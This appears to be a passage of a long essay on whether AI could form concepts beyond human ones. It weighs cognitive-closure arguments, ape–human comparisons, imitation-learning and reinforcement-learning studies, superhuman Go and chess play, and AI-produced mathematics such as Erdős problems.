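Dennett (1991), in *The Brain and its Boundaries*, objects that the monkey is a poor example because it does not understand the question either and is "not even a little bit" baffled. But we understand the questions about consciousness well enough to write books on them. Dennett asks for an example of a creature that definitely understands a question but can never understand the answer. McGinn suggests that children are often in this position, but they can come to understand the answer as they grow up. His other example, a mind that only copies what it perceives, is imaginary.

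This is a strong reply about consciousness, but it is less reassuring about AI. If a monkey cannot even ask about electrons, there may be questions we cannot ask, and an AI might answer them without our ever having known they existed.

Dennett also argues that we should not judge human understanding by what the brain can do unaided. Without pencil and paper, our brains probably could not grasp long division, let alone calculus, and he regards language as the greatest aid of all. He notes that Fodor and the linguist Noam Chomsky, who both believe in closure, also say that people can understand infinitely many sentences, and he asks why those would not include the sentences that state the solution. One answer is that the infinity exists only in principle. "The cheese that the rat that the cat that the dog chased bit ate was old" is grammatical, but almost nobody can follow it by ear. On paper,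 however, anyone can work it out in a minute, which supports Dennett's argument that such aids extend what people can understand. He accepts that some phenomena may defy human understanding forever, but denies that McGinn has found one.

Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, argue that McGinn confuses two meanings of "understand". One is having a true theory of something, and the other is feeling that the theory makes sense. Physicists can calculate with a very accurate theory of particles that can be in two places at once, but the theory may never feel natural to anyone. Even if McGinn is right that the solution would always baffle us, science might still find it.

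In the same way, neurologists could test an AI's formula and treat patients with it without having any sense of why it works. But Vlerick and Boudry's examples all come from science that humans managed to do, so they can't show that we would always find the theory by ourselves. Vlerick and Boudry admit that refuting McGinn's argument does not prove that human minds can understand everything.

In *Too hard for our kind of mind*, a review of McGinn's book in the London Review of Books, Fodor considers whether we are not smart enough for the problem of consciousness or merely "smart in the wrong way", and suggests that the two may amount to the same thing. The distinction may matter for AI, because a machine that thought as we do, only better, might get stuck on the same problems as us, while a machine with a different design might not, even if it were worse than us at most other things.

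### What the comparison with apes needs

Chimpanzees are the best evidence that one mind can be unable to understand what another can. In the online supplement to If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that human brains seem broadly similar to chimpanzee brains but three to four times larger, yet only humans build rockets and cities. If such a modest change had such large effects, another one might produce a mind that surpasses ours as ours surpasses a chimpanzee's. Bostrom's comparison of superintelligence with the gap between humans and animals supports much the same conclusion.

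The inference depends on three assumptions. The first is that the difference in ability comes from the brain and not from the knowledge that humans have handed down. The second is that the change in the brain was modest, so something like it could plausibly happen again. The third is that another such change is possible beyond the human level. Deutsch can accept the first two but not the third, because he thinks our ancestors crossed the only threshold there is. We know of only one crossing, so we can't infer from it how many thresholds exist.

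There is fairly good evidence that the change was modest. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel developed a way to count neurons by dissolving brain tissue into an even mixture of cell nuclei and counting the nuclei in a small sample. In 2009 she and her colleagues reported that four adult human brains had an average of 86 billion neurons, about what one would expect of any primate with a brain as large as ours. She therefore describes the human brain as a scaled-up primate brain. Our cerebral cortex has about 16 billion neurons, compared with perhaps six or seven billion in a chimpanzee's.

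Her later work also helps explain why elephants, with larger brains, don't outthink us. An elephant has about three times as many neurons as a human, but nearly all of them are in the cerebellum, which is mostly known for coordinating movement. The elephant's cortex has fewer than six billion. But neuron counts don't settle what makes humans special. Other researchers, using a different method, estimated that the long-finned pilot whale has about 37 billion neurons in its cortex, more than twice as many as humans. Counts also don't measure changes in how neurons connect.

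### Brains or culture

In 2007, the psychologist Esther Herrmann and her colleagues tested whether humans are more intelligent than apes in every respect. They gave the same set of tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half. On tasks about the physical world, such as keeping track of a hidden reward or judging which of two amounts was larger, the children and the chimpanzees both succeeded about 68% of the time, and the orangutans 59%. On social tasks, such as copying a demonstrated solution or working out what a person was trying to do, the children succeeded about 74% of the time and the two ape species 33% to 36%.

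Herrmann and her colleagues conclude that young humans have a special talent for learning from others, and that culture supplies much of the rest. Critics, including the primatologist Christophe Boesch, objected that the comparison was unfair because the children had a parent with them and dealt with a member of their own species, while the apes dealt with a human. These differences could explain part of the gap on the social tasks, but they make the chimpanzees' equal score on the physical tasks more impressive. If humans have a general advantage in reasoning, it did not show at that age.

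Derek Penn, Keith Holyoak and Daniel Povinelli take the opposite view in *Darwin's Mistake* (2008), a review of other researchers' experiments. They argue that only humans can reason about relations between relations, as in the analogy that a glove is to a hand as a sock is to a foot. When other animals seem to do so, Penn and his co-authors usually find a simpler explanation. For instance, pigeons and baboons can learn to tell a display of 16 identical pictures from one of 16 different pictures, which suggests that they have the concepts "same" and "different". But they do much worse with only a few pictures, probably because they respond to how varied the display looks, and two different pictures don't look very varied.

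If *Darwin's Mistake* is right, human and animal minds differ in kind, and the difference affects nearly everything, including language, causal reasoning and the understanding of other minds. People who expect qualitatively smarter AI should want this finding to be true more than any other. But Penn and his co-authors can always look for a simpler explanation when an animal succeeds, and they are less strict with humans. In 2015, Anna Smirnova and colleagues reported that two hooded crows could match pairs of pictures by whether the items in each pair were the same or different, without training on that particular task. If crows can do this, the line between human and animal minds is less sharp than *Darwin's Mistake* suggests.

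The anthropologist Joseph Henrich gives most of the credit to culture. *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) describes how the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills ran out of food in the Australian interior in 1861. The local Aboriginal people lived partly on nardoo, a fern whose spore cases are toxic unless properly prepared. The explorers ate it without preparing it fully and starved despite eating plenty, while the one man who lived with the local people until rescue came survived. The explorers were healthy adults with modern human brains and a strong motive to think hard. Henrich concludes that individuals are not clever enough to work out how to live in such a place, and that they rely on methods that many generations have improved without necessarily knowing why they work.

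Deutsch's account of human origins is partly similar. He thinks our ancestors had the capacity for science for hundreds of thousands of years but used their creativity mainly to imitate one another, and almost nothing changed in that time. If brains like ours can go that long without inventing much, having a human brain is not enough to produce a civilisation.

But culture can't be the whole explanation, because something in the brain has to make it possible. Chimpanzees don't acquire human culture even when people try to teach it to them. In the 1970s the psychologist Herbert Terrace had a chimpanzee named Nim raised by people who taught him sign language. Nim learned about 125 signs, but he mostly used them to ask for things, and his longest sequence, 16 signs, mostly repeated a demand for an orange.

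A simple model shows how a small difference in brains could then have enormous effects. Suppose each generation keeps a fraction *r* of what the previous one knew and adds *k* new discoveries. Its stock of knowledge will level off at

*k* / (1 − *r*).

The stock levels off at ten generations' worth of discoveries if *r* is 0.9, and at 100 if *r* is 0.99. A 10% improvement in how well the young learn from the old thus yields ten times as much knowledge, even though individuals are no better at discovering things. If *r* reaches 1, knowledge grows without limit.

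This is a problem for the comparison with apes. If our ancestors got ahead mainly by raising *r*, a future mind cannot get ahead the same way, because *r* cannot go above 1 and books have already brought it close to that limit. AI copies would still gain something by starting with an expert's knowledge, but the broad-expert account already includes that advantage. The comparison supports the qualitative account only to the extent that the change in our brains also let individuals think thoughts that no chimpanzee could, as Penn and his co-authors argue. It probably did, since Nim had good teachers and never came close to learning grammar. It is unclear how much of the gap between humans and chimpanzees this explains.

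### The width of the human range

Bostrom and Yudkowsky also argue that the gap between the least and most intelligent humans is small compared with the full range of possible minds. A village idiot and Einstein both have human brains, and a mouse is much further from either of them than they are from each other. The difference between the two looks huge to us because we spend our lives comparing people. On this view, a steadily improving AI would spend very little time near the human level, so it would be only a broad expert for a brief period.

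One way to check this is to measure how long machines took to go from the level of a human beginner to that of the best humans. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has done this for several tasks. Machines took around 50 years in chess, and about 20 to get from beginner to a high professional level in the computer game StarCraft. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020) reports that Go took more than 30 years, ending in 2017.

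Draughts is especially informative because it has a known upper limit, perfect play. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020), programs took at least 33 years, and probably about 38, to go from beginner to superhuman level, which they reached in 1994. They reached perfect play only 13 years later. On this measure, crossing the human range took well over half the time from the first program to perfect play, the opposite of what Bostrom and Yudkowsky would lead us to expect.

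AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet image* (2020) finds that programs took over 14 years to match an untrained person at sorting photographs into categories, then only three more to match a trained one. Language models have since crossed the range of human performance on some tasks even faster. In 2023 OpenAI said that GPT-4 scored in about the top 10% of test takers on a simulated bar exam, while GPT-3.5 had scored in the bottom 10%. A later analysis by Eric Martínez put GPT-4 only near the middle of those who pass, which is still a large improvement over GPT-3.5.

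Years are a crude measure of the distance between skill levels. If computing power per dollar doubles every two years, the same budget buys about 34 million times as much after 50 years, so chess programs may have improved quickly across a wide range of skill. The starting dates are also uncertain. *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, a follow-up project, notes that for some tasks researchers tested their programs only against experts, so nobody recorded when the programs overtook beginners.

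The deeper problem with AI Impacts' figures is that a beginner and a champion differ mostly in training, whereas Bostrom and Yudkowsky are talking about brains. The figures show that human *performance* varies widely, which is compatible with human brains all being much alike. If both are true, that would favor Deutsch and Henrich, since it means learning can take nearly identical brains a very long way. A believer in the qualitative account can point out that training does not turn most physicists into Einstein, so small differences between brains must sometimes matter a great deal. Measuring how much they matter would require comparing people with the same training, which these figures do not do.

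They do give some reason to doubt that AI will move quickly through the range of human ability in every field at once. A machine may take three years to go from novice to expert in one field and 40 in another.

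## Whether learning from human work keeps AI within human concepts

Even if some concepts are beyond human minds, an AI would need a way to reach them, and today's AI learns mostly from human writing. Genewein and colleagues include an "abstraction barrier" among the possible obstacles between AGI and superintelligence. This is the hypothesis that AI trained mainly on human work cannot form basic concepts that humans have not already formed. Such a system might recombine our concepts better than any person could, but it would be superhuman only in speed and memory.

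### The abstraction barrier

Alexander Lerchner of Google DeepMind formulated the hypothesis in 2026. He argues that computation only manipulates symbols, and that no new basic concept can arise unless somebody who experiences the world connects the symbols to it. People developed the concept of force by pushing things, watching what happened and arguing about it for centuries, whereas a language model learns the word from millions of sentences that already use it correctly.

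*Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026), which cites Lerchner, helpfully distinguishes new basic concepts from other new ideas by whether they make later observations much shorter to describe. For example, a stone falling from rest has dropped 4.9 metres after one second, 19.6 after two, 44.1 after three and 78.4 after four. Someone who has the concept of constant acceleration can calculate all these distances from the stone's acceleration, 9.8 metres per second squared, instead of having to remember each one.

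Lerchner's argument supports the barrier less well than it seems to. As *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) explains, his main target is the claim that language models or future AGI could be conscious. Even if he is right that they could not, they might still form concepts, unless forming a concept requires conscious experience. The standard of shorter descriptions doesn't require experience. In 2012 researchers at Google and Stanford trained a network on ten million unlabelled images from YouTube videos, and one of its units came to respond to cats. The network extracted this category from raw pixels, though cats are not a new concept and people had chosen what to film.

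Genewein and colleagues illustrate the barrier with a thought experiment. Suppose developers trained a modern model on as much text as they use today, but the text contained only science from before Newton. They think the model would be very unlikely to reason its way to general relativity, let alone quantum mechanics, without calculus, universal gravitation or electromagnetism. They suspect that AI's rapid progress on benchmarks reflects mastery of what humans already know, and so doesn't show that AI will move beyond human reasoning as quickly.

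The thought experiment takes away observations as well as concepts. Scholars of 1650 limited to the same texts would not have discovered quantum mechanics either, because nobody had yet seen spectral lines or radioactivity. A fairer test would use a discovery for which the older texts already contained the evidence.

Part of Newton's law of gravitation follows from earlier results. In 1619 Johannes Kepler published the rule that the square of a planet's year, *T*, is proportional to the cube of its distance from the Sun, *r*. In 1673 Christiaan Huygens published results on circular motion which imply that a body moving in a circle accelerates towards the centre at 4π²*r*/*T*². If *T*² is proportional to *r*³, this acceleration is proportional to *r*/*r*³, or 1/*r*², so the Sun's pull must weaken with the square of the distance. Several of Newton's contemporaries also reached this result.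 Newton went further when he saw that the force that holds the Moon in its orbit also makes an apple fall. Researchers have begun to train models on old texts, which may make it possible to test whether a model could do the same. A model that derived only the 1/*r*² rule would be recombining old ideas, but one that arrived at universal gravitation would have gone beyond the human concepts it learned from.

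The barrier is also a bigger problem for the broad-expert account than it seems. The best human experts sometimes form new concepts, so an AI that never could would lack the ability we most admire in them.

Genewein and colleagues concede that groups of such systems might still be superhuman, even if the barrier kept each member at about the level of an AGI. This is plausible for problems that can be solved with known concepts. But they define superintelligence as outperforming tens of thousands of experts who work on a problem for ten years. Those experts might invent the concept they need in that time, and then even a million AI copies that couldn't invent concepts would do worse than the experts.

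### How a model can outdo its teachers

A model trained to predict human text could become more capable than the people who wrote it, because predicting a text can be harder than writing it. Someone who writes "10,403 = 101 × 103" can pick two prime numbers and multiply them. A model that reads from left to right sees 10,403 first, so to predict the rest it has to find the factors, which is much harder than multiplying when the numbers are long. Yudkowsky made this argument in 2023, and it applies to science too. Doctors who report a trial of an Alzheimer's drug learned the result from their patients, but a model that has read only the description of the trial has to work out the likely result.

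Training therefore keeps rewarding improvement beyond what the writers knew, but the reward may be tiny. If the model raises its probability for the right result from 0.5 to 0.9, its penalty on that word falls from about 0.69 to 0.11. But if only one word in 10,000 is of this kind, the average penalty falls by just 0.00006, and the model can gain far more by improving its grammar and knowledge of common facts. Imitation thus has no built-in ceiling at the human level, which refutes the simplest case for the barrier but does not show that any model has formed a new concept this way.

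A model can also beat its teachers without any new idea, by averaging out their mistakes. Suppose that 40% of weak chess players find the best move in a position, and the rest divide evenly among six wrong moves, with 10% choosing each. A program that always plays the most popular move will get this position right every time. If a game has five such positions, a typical player will find all five best moves about 1% of the time (0.4^5), while the program always will. This method, called plurality voting, works only when people make different mistakes. If 45% of the players chose the same wrong move and 40% found the best one, the program would play the wrong move every time.

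Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, tested this with about a billion real chess games from the website Lichess. They trained small language models to predict the next move, using only games by players below a certain rating. The models received the moves as text, without a board or the rules. A setting called temperature controls how a model chooses its moves. At a temperature of 1, it picks each move as often as it predicts players would, and near zero, it almost always picks the most likely move.

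At temperatures near zero, the models that learned from players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at about 1500. Most of the improvement came from a small number of positions, as one would expect if weak players lose mainly through occasional blunders. Zhang and colleagues also prove that, in a simplified setting, a model at temperature 1 can never outperform the best player it learned from.

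The third model learned from players rated up to 1500 and did not improve on them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 is like a 1500 player who makes random errors, but that a 1500 player is not like a 2000 player who does the same. The better players' moves were less varied, so there was less error to average out, and presumably none of them had the knowledge needed to play better. *Transcendence* warns against taking its result as evidence that a model can find solutions no human expert could devise.

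Later work separates averaging from other ways a model can surpass the experts it learns from. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained models on texts by simulated experts about fictional people and places. When 100 experts each had about 20% of the facts right and made independent errors, the model answered over 80% of questions correctly. In another experiment, experts shared misconceptions but wrote mostly about what they knew. With enough experts, the model became almost perfectly accurate, even if each expert knew only 1% of the facts.

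A third experiment required the model to combine knowledge from different experts. One expert might know the city where someone was born, and another might know which country that city is in, but neither could name the person's country of birth. The model answered 34% of such questions correctly, compared with 20% for a simple shortcut. When it could first write down the intermediate step, such as the city, it answered over 60% correctly. Swanson's fish-oil idea combined facts from separate literatures in the same way. All of Abreu and colleagues' results are what one would expect of a broad expert. They say that their framework does not cover "skill discovery", in which a model would acquire a skill that none of its sources had.

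### Whether reinforcement learning adds new reasoning

Reinforcement learning is a more direct way for AI to get beyond human concepts, because it rewards attempts that succeed, whether or not a person would have made them. AlphaZero has already done this in chess, forming concepts that were new to grandmasters. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) recounts that four grandmasters were able to learn some of them.

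Language models start by learning from human text. Developers usually then give them reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program grades each attempt. This training greatly improves their test scores, but researchers disagree about whether it gives models new reasoning abilities or only makes them use their existing ones more reliably.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models trained with reinforcement learning with their "base models", the same models before that training. They measured pass@*k*, the share of problems a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. Pass@1 measures how reliable the model is, while pass@*k* for a large *k* roughly measures how many problems it can solve at all.

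The trained models did better when given only a few attempts at each problem. But with tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models overtook them on every benchmark. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems in 128 attempts than its trained version.

An example shows how training can have both effects. Suppose a base model solves problem A in 5% of its attempts and problem B in 2%. With 256 attempts at each, it will almost certainly solve both. Training then raises its success rate on A to 90% but lowers its success rate on B to zero, because the approach that works for A has replaced the one that works for B. Average pass@1 rises from 3.5% to 45%, while average pass@256 falls from over 99% to 50%.

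With so many attempts, a model might guess the right number. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind the base model's correct answers to the hardest school problems it had solved, and found at least one valid argument for 24 of 25 problems. They also found that the base model gave fairly high probability to solutions the trained model had written. They conclude that current training makes good reasoning more frequent but doesn't create it. Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's worked solutions, extended the range of problems the model could solve. They left open whether much more reinforcement learning would too.

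One answer is *BroRL*, in which Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) took a small model that had stopped improving after 3,000 steps of reinforcement learning with 16 attempts per problem. When they continued training it with 512 attempts per problem, it began to improve again. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has only a 15% chance of producing a success to learn from in 16 attempts, but a chance of over 99% in 512. Liu and colleagues argue that some apparent limits of this training come from too little exploration. That seems right, but higher scores alone don't refute Yue and colleagues, who agree that the training raises scores.

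*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) challenges the measure more directly. Standard training makes about eight attempts per problem. If one of the eight succeeds, the model's success rate is probably around 1/8, so its chance of solving the problem at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) is already 1 − (7/8)^256, which is practically 1. More practice on that problem cannot raise pass@256, but it makes the model's answers more alike, so the model loses unusual approaches that other problems need. In the paper's experiments, the last 15 of 20 rounds of training raised the average single-attempt success rate (pass@1) on two benchmarks only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

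A model can therefore solve fewer problems overall after training and still solve some new ones. Chen and colleagues found that ordinary training made some problems solvable that the base model had failed 256 times, but that the model lost the ability to solve a larger number of others. When they trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. This training could only make the failed approaches less likely, so it must have raised the probability of approaches that the model rarely tried. *Flat-RLVR* (2026) reports similar gains and losses from a standard method, after which the model newly solved 5.4% of problems and lost 6.3% of those the base model could solve.

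These gains are good evidence against the claim that reinforcement learning can only narrow what a model can do. They are weaker evidence that it produces new reasoning, because 256 failures before training do not prove that the model could never have solved the problem. A model that succeeds in 0.2% of its attempts will fail 256 times in a row about 60% of the time. If training then raises its success rate to 5%, it has made a rare line of reasoning more common, which is what Yue and colleagues say reinforcement learning does. Chen and colleagues also used only one set of training problems, and their models had about seven billion adjustable values, which is small by current standards.

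*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes a method that finds problems at the edge of a model's ability, adds guidance from a teacher, and then uses reinforcement learning so that the model retains the new methods. The method raised pass@1 and pass@256 in three families of models. But the teacher supplied the new methods, so the result is little evidence of whether a model could have found them alone.

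The newest studies mostly find that the training changes fairly little. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) describes a trained model that wrote "Wait" about 5.7 times per answer, compared with 0.3 times for its base model. When the researchers replaced only a few of the base model's word choices with the trained model's, the hybrid solved more problems within 256 attempts (pass@256) than the trained model did. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) examined how models internally represent arithmetic errors, and concludes that training changes which answers they give but largely preserves those representations. These findings fit Yue and colleagues' view, although a few well-placed decisions can matter a great deal. For example, a mathematician who learns when to stop and check her work may solve problems she never could before.

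### New combinations of old skills

If reinforcement learning does create something new, it probably does so by chaining together many steps that a model can already take. Suppose a solution needs 20 steps and the model gets each one right 10% of the time. It will find the whole solution once in 10^20 attempts, which in practice means never. If training on shorter problems raises each step to 90%, the model will find the solution in about 12% of its attempts. The base model could have written the solution too, but only in the sense that random typing could have. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that with an astronomically large number of attempts, even random text would eventually contain the right answer.

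The evidence on whether models learn to build such chains is mixed. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, used a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. After reinforcement learning, their models could solve puzzles with more numbers than they had practised with, and puzzles whose solutions had an unfamiliar structure. *Composition-RL* (2026) reports that practice on pairs of linked problems raised a small model's accuracy on chains of three from 40% to 69%.

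Other experiments found less. *OMEGA* (2025) reports that models which had mastered two mathematical skills separately usually failed when a problem required both. On problems that required a new strategy, accuracy stayed near zero after training in most settings. In *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning helped a model solve chains of three to five algebra problems, but only if its earlier training had included chains of two. Without those examples it did not improve, even though it could solve each part. The paper notes that a 2025 experiment had found the opposite. Perhaps a model needs to have seen some chained problems before it can learn to solve longer chains, and experiments differ in how many their models have seen.

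Even if experiments clearly showed that reinforcement learning takes a model beyond its base model, that would settle less about the abstraction barrier than the participants' language suggests. They compare a model with its earlier version on problems that people set and can solve, so a model might go well beyond its base model and remain well within human mathematics. A long chain of familiar steps can also amount to a great discovery without containing a concept that is new to us, as the very long proofs discussed earlier could. Evidence of new concepts has to come from cases in which AI goes beyond what humans know.

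### Learning from experience

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, argue that AI will outgrow human data by learning mainly from the results of its own actions. They envision agents that learn continuously over months or years, act in the world as well as in conversation, and may come to reason in ways unlike human thought. Their most important proposal is to reward measurable results, such as a patient's resting heart rate or the strength of a new material, rather than an expert's judgment of an idea nobody has tried yet. An AI trained on such judgments cannot learn to prefer good ideas that the expert underrates.

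In their version of the pre-Newtonian thought experiment, an AI that had learned only from human thought of 5,000 years ago might explain physical events by spirits, and one that had learned from the thought of 300 years ago would use Newton's mechanics. They agree with Genewein and colleagues that imitation alone would probably keep an AI within the concepts it learned. But they point out that people moved on by forming hypotheses and running experiments, and they see no reason why an AI could not do the same. Genewein and colleagues accept much of this, since they suggest that systems might get past the barrier by forming concepts from raw sensor data and testing them through interaction with the world. That suggestion is in tension with Lerchner's original argument, because if only a conscious being can form a new concept, the extra data a computer gets from cameras and robot arms would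 not help.

The main objection is that the physical world is slow. Genewein and colleagues call this the "Embodied Bottleneck". An AI may propose new laws or biological mechanisms at digital speed, but it has to test them in the physical world, where chemical reactions take time and heavy objects are hard to move. An AI can gain experience quickly in mathematics, where a computer might check one short proof per second, or more than 300 million in ten years. But if each trial of an Alzheimer's drug takes three years, only three can be run one after another in that time.

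Accurate simulations can help because they let developers produce more experience by using more computers. Genewein and colleagues doubt that anyone can simulate new organisms or the weather precisely enough over long periods, so biology may be among the last fields to benefit.

But forming a concept may require fewer new experiments than confirming it. Kepler found his laws in observations the astronomer Tycho Brahe had already made. Hospitals hold years of brain scans and blood tests from people who later developed Alzheimer's, and an AI might find a pattern in them that neurologists have no concept for. It would then need a trial only to test a treatment based on that pattern. Human scientists also have to wait for trials, so this bottleneck is a reason to expect slower progress from any kind of AI, but it doesn't imply that an AI would be limited to concepts we already have.

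## What superhuman game play and AI-made mathematics show

Board games don't have the delays that medicine has. Machines have beaten the best humans at chess since 1997 and at Go since 2016, so people have had years to find out whether they can understand how the machines play.

### Move 37

In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo played five games of Go against Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, and won four. On move 37 of the second game, it placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, diagonally above one of Lee's stones on the fourth. Strong players had long avoided moves like this because playing there lets the opponent take solid territory along the side. Some commentators thought the move was a mistake, but the stone turned out to be well placed for later fights in the centre, and AlphaGo won the game.

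AlphaGo had learned partly from humans. DeepMind trained one network to predict strong players' moves in about 30 million positions, improved it through self-play, and trained a second network to estimate who would win from any position. During a game, the program used the first network to pick moves to consider and the second to help judge the resulting positions. AlphaGo estimated that a human would play move 37 about once in 10,000 times, but its search correctly rated the move highly.

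That does not put the move beyond human ability. In the fourth game, Lee won after playing a move that AlphaGo had also given about a one in 10,000 chance of a human playing. Professionals also learned a great deal from the programs. Many began invading their opponent's corners very early in the game, which their teachers had told them not to do.

*Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) analyzes more than 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021, using a superhuman program to estimate how each move affected the player's chance of winning. The quality of play had changed little for decades, but it rose after AlphaGo. Players also made more moves that nobody had played before in the same position, and these new moves were better than earlier novel moves.

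A Go program judged the moves, so a player who memorised a program's usual openings would score well without understanding them. The new moves are some evidence that players were not just copying, though a professional could have prepared them before the game with a program's help.

### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tested more directly whether people can learn a machine's ideas. They looked inside AlphaZero, which had learned chess without human games, for concepts that humans might not have.

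AlphaZero's network turns each chess position into a long list of numbers, *z*. Schut and colleagues compared positions on the line of play the program chose with positions on lines it considered and rejected. They searched for a list of weights, *v*, that gave the chosen positions the higher score:

*v* · *z*(chosen) ≥ *v* · *z*(rejected).

They preferred solutions in which most weights were zero, so that each *v* would represent something fairly specific. If one *v* worked across many positions, they treated it as a concept that guided the program's play.

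Many of these concepts were useless or already familiar, so the researchers filtered them. They trained a weaker version of AlphaZero on examples of each concept and kept the concept only if the weaker version then chose better moves in other positions where the concept applied. They also dropped concepts that they could describe about as well with patterns from human games as with patterns from AlphaZero's games.

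Four leading grandmasters then tried to solve chess puzzles based on the remaining concepts. After seeing AlphaZero's solutions, without any explanation in words, they tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. All four scored higher on the new puzzles, by about 6 to 42 percentage points.

The experiment was small, with only 12 to 16 puzzles per round, so the smallest gain was a single extra puzzle. It also had no comparison group that practised without seeing AlphaZero's solutions. The study filtered out any concept that the weaker network could not learn, and those are the concepts most likely to be too hard for people. It is good evidence that people can learn some of AlphaZero's new ideas, but it provides little evidence about whether they can learn all of them.

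Strong Go programs have also had weaknesses that amateurs could exploit. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, who was well below professional level, won 14 of 15 games against a leading program with an encircling tactic that another program had found.

Games therefore show that AI can have ideas that are new to humans. They are weaker evidence that advanced AI would think in ways we could not follow, since experts have understood the ideas that anyone has tried to teach them. But Go and chess have exact rules, both players see the whole board, and every game ends with a clear result. Scientists have no complete list of options to choose from, and they often have to decide what would count as success.

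### Problems with known answers and open problems

Mathematics is partly like a board game. Its rules of proof are exact, and a computer can check a proof written in Lean. But it has no fixed board, and mathematicians often have to invent the objects their proofs are about.

Few tests made up of math problems with known answers are still hard for AI. Epoch AI's FrontierMath consists of original problems with answers that a program can check. Its hardest level, Tier 4, contains research-level problems that could take a specialist weeks. When Epoch launched Tier 4 in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it. Epoch later found errors in many FrontierMath problems and issued a corrected set in June 2026. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the 43 corrected Tier 4 problems and then solved the last one that no AI had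 solved.

Open problems are much harder. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left more than a thousand questions, and Epoch tested AI on 68 that were still unsolved. In a run with a fixed budget, AI solved two, or about 3%.

The gap between 97.6% and 3% shows that an AI can score almost perfectly on expert-level questions and still fail at nearly everything beyond them, as one would expect of a broad expert. It does not show that AI can only repeat what humans know. FrontierMath consists of problems that an expert could solve, while the problems still on Erdős's list are there because experts could not solve them or because few have tried. A human specialist with a fixed number of hours for each of the 68 problems would probably solve none.

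People can also easily mistake an old result for a new one. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a manager at OpenAI, wrote that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, replied that "open" on his site meant only that he did not know a solution. GPT-5 had found solutions in existing papers and had not proved anything new, though this is useful work of the kind Don Swanson did with fish oil.

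### An old formula in a new place

Within months, AI was solving Erdős problems that really were open. Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026) describes how Liam Price, a 23-year-old amateur, used ChatGPT to solve problem 1196, which was about 60 years old. The AI supplied the main idea, and leading mathematicians checked it.

The problem is about primitive sets, which are sets of whole numbers, such as the primes, in which no member divides another. Erdős and his colleagues asked whether, for a primitive set whose members are all very large, the sum of 1/(*a* log *a*) over every member *a* must be less than 1 plus an amount that shrinks towards zero as the members get larger. The answer is yes, and the proof uses a random walk.

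The walk starts at a huge number. Each step divides the current number *n* by a randomly chosen prime power that divides *n*, where each power of a prime *p* has probability log *p* / log *n*. For *n* = 12, the choices are 2, 4 and 3, and their probabilities add up to 1 because log 2 + log 2 + log 3 = log 12.

Every number the walk reaches divides all the numbers before it, so the walk can meet a primitive set at most once. We can choose the starting point so that the walk visits each large number *a* with probability close to 1/(*a* log *a*). The sum of these probabilities over the members of the set is the chance that the walk meets the set, so it can't be greater than 1.

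Number theorists have known for more than a century that the logarithms add up in this way, and random walks are just as familiar, but nobody seems to have combined them for this purpose. A mathematics student can follow the method in an afternoon. This new use of known ideas supports the broad-expert account, although the AI also had to avoid a habit that the experts shared. The mathematician Terence Tao told Scientific American that the people who had worked on the problem had all taken a slightly wrong turn at the start.

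In an interview with Nautilus, Hector Zenil of King's College London called some of these recent proofs very creative. He stressed that the systems behind them now combine language models with symbolic tools that reason by explicit rules. His own test measures how well a system finds a short rule behind a sequence and uses it to predict what comes next. Some newer language models did worse on it than older ones, which he takes as a sign that developers tune models to human tests. The result predates the strongest models of late 2026, but it is a reason not to conclude from a few brilliant proofs that AI systems are good at abstraction in general.

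### How OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof works

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. For a fluid that cannot be compressed, the main one is

∂*u*/∂*t* + (*u* · ∇)*u* = −∇*p* + Δ*u* + *f*.

Here *u* is the velocity at each point, *p* is the pressure and *f* is any outside force, such as gravity. The left side is the fluid's acceleration, and Δ*u* represents viscosity, the internal friction that evens out differences in speed. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million to anyone who could prove that smooth three-dimensional flows always stay smooth, or find one that does not.

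OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), released on 8 September, announced a flow in which the fluid starts at rest and a smooth force acts on it. Within a finite time, the fluid's speed near one point grows without limit, while its total energy stays finite.

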